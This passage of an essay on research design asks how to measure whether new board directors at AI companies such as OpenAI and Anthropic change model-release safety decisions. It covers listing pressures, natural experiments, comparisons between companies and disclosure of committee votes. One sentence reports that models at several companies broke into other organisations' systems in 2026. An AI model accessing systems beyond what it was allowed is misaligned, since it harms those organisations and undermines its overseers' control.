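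Preparing for a stock-market listing could affect safety decisions as well as board appointments. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public and that OpenAI was expected to follow. A company preparing to list might hold back a risky model because an accident would scare investors, or release one early to show that it is growing. A researcher who ignored the listing could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of new directors, without knowing which.

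These pressures could also affect the legal conditions. A critic of OpenAI told *Fortune* that if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to change their agreement. If the attorneys general agreed, the requirements for OpenAI's board would partly reflect what investors wanted.

### Ways to separate cause from coincidence

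To find out whether directors affect safety decisions, researchers need to study board changes that happen for reasons unrelated to safety. They could look for such changes in four ways.

If a company's rules set the date a new director joins, a sudden incident can't explain the timing. Anthropic's trust comes closest to this arrangement, because Morley and colleagues helped design its power over the board to grow in stages. But the trust chose when to use that power, and it may have waited for a suitable moment.

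A researcher can partly avoid this problem by comparing decisions before and after the date when the trust gained the right to a seat, whether or not it had filled the seat. This would measure the effect of the right, which is probably smaller than the effect of a director. Some of the trust's rights also depended on how much money Anthropic had raised, so the trust gained them as Anthropic's models became more powerful. More delays after such a date might therefore be due to more dangerous models rather than to the trust's new rights.

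**Appointments required by regulators.** Duchin and colleagues used this approach with the Sarbanes-Oxley rules, which some companies already met. The attorneys general required a change only at OpenAI, partly because of concerns about the company, and let it choose whom to appoint. No similar company avoided the requirement by chance.

A general law would give researchers much more evidence. If Congress adopted Fan and Nguyen's proposal to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board, researchers could compare companies that already had one with those that had to create one. If the law applied only above a certain size, they could also compare companies just above the threshold with those just below it, which should otherwise be similar. But only a dozen or so companies are developing the most capable models, so there might be just one or two on each side.

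When a director leaves because of death or serious illness, the departure is unrelated to the company's next model, so it can help show whether a change of directors affects safety decisions. Graham and colleagues used the deaths of chief executives in a similar way. The closest case at AI companies is Larry Summers's resignation from OpenAI's board in November 2025, which was also unrelated to its models.

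Summers had no safety background and was not on the Safety and Security Committee, so his departure should have had little effect on releases. Researchers can therefore use it as a placebo test, a check for an effect where little or none is expected. If OpenAI's safety decisions changed sharply after he left, that would suggest something else was changing at the time, and researchers should be wary of attributing similar changes after Christiano joined to his arrival.

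Most departures of safety experts are less useful to researchers. Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano left Anthropic's trust for other work, not in response to a particular model, but experts may be more willing to take another job if they feel a company isn't listening to them. Researchers can also learn more from sudden departures about the effect of losing a director than about the effect of gaining one, and the two may differ.

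**Comparisons with other companies.** Researchers often compare the change at a company that got new directors with the change at similar companies that did not:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

Here A₁ and A₂ are the shares of models that the company delayed before and after its board changed, and B₁ and B₂ are the shares at the other companies over the same periods. Suppose the company goes from delaying 10% of its models to 40%, while the other companies go from 10% to 30%. Subtracting their 20-point rise from the company's 30-point rise leaves an estimated effect of 10 percentage points.

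This method removes the effect of any concern that all the companies share equally. It assumes that without the new directors, the company would have changed as much as its rivals did, which is doubtful here. Anthropic and Meta also found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems in 2026, but the incident at OpenAI was arguably the most serious, so OpenAI had more reason to become careful regardless of who was on its board.

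Rivals also react to each other. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson reported that some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models, and thought Anthropic might want to take advantage of the delay. If one company's delay leads another to release its model sooner, the gap between the two grows for reasons unrelated to the second company's directors, and the comparison would exaggerate the effect of the new board.

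Each design needs data that companies mostly keep private:

| Design | Data needed | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Dates when each right to a seat began, dates of appointments, decisions on both sides of those dates | Anthropic's charter and announcements give many of the dates; there is no full list of decisions |
| Required appointments | The requirement, the companies it covers, their boards and decisions before and after | The agreement with California is public; OpenAI's contract on the approval right and its committee's decisions are not |
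| Unexpected departures | The true reason for leaving, committee memberships, later votes | Dates and stated reasons are often public; votes are not |
| Comparison with other companies | Every model that each company considered releasing, including those it delayed or cancelled | Releases are public; most delays and cancellations are not |

Cancelled models are especially hard to count. OpenAI did not confirm that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra until *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. A company whose staff talk to journalists could look more cautious than one that cancels just as many models in secret.

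Even perfect records might not contain enough decisions to show whether new directors made a difference. Suppose new directors raised the share of models that a company delays from 10% to 30%, a very large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 0.05 significance level, a researcher would need about 62 models before the change and 62 after it. Few boards keep the same members long enough to review that many major models. Counting smaller decisions, such as restrictions on a model's use inside the company, would help, but many never reach the directors.

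Researchers could learn more from each decision if they knew what the staff had recommended. If the committee delayed a model that OpenAI's managers wanted to release, its influence would be visible without comparing OpenAI with other companies. Its agreement to a delay the managers had already recommended would reveal little about its influence. Comparing recommendations with votes before and after a new director joined would also show whether that director, or anyone else, had started to vote differently.

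OpenAI Group has to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to say when and how the committee has required changes or delayed releases. For each model, the company could give the staff's recommendation, the committee's decision, any conditions it set and when it received the test results. The company could publish this some months after a release and leave out technical details that would help attackers or competitors. Directors might speak less freely if their individual votes would be published, but the number of votes on each side would still show whether a new member could have changed the result.
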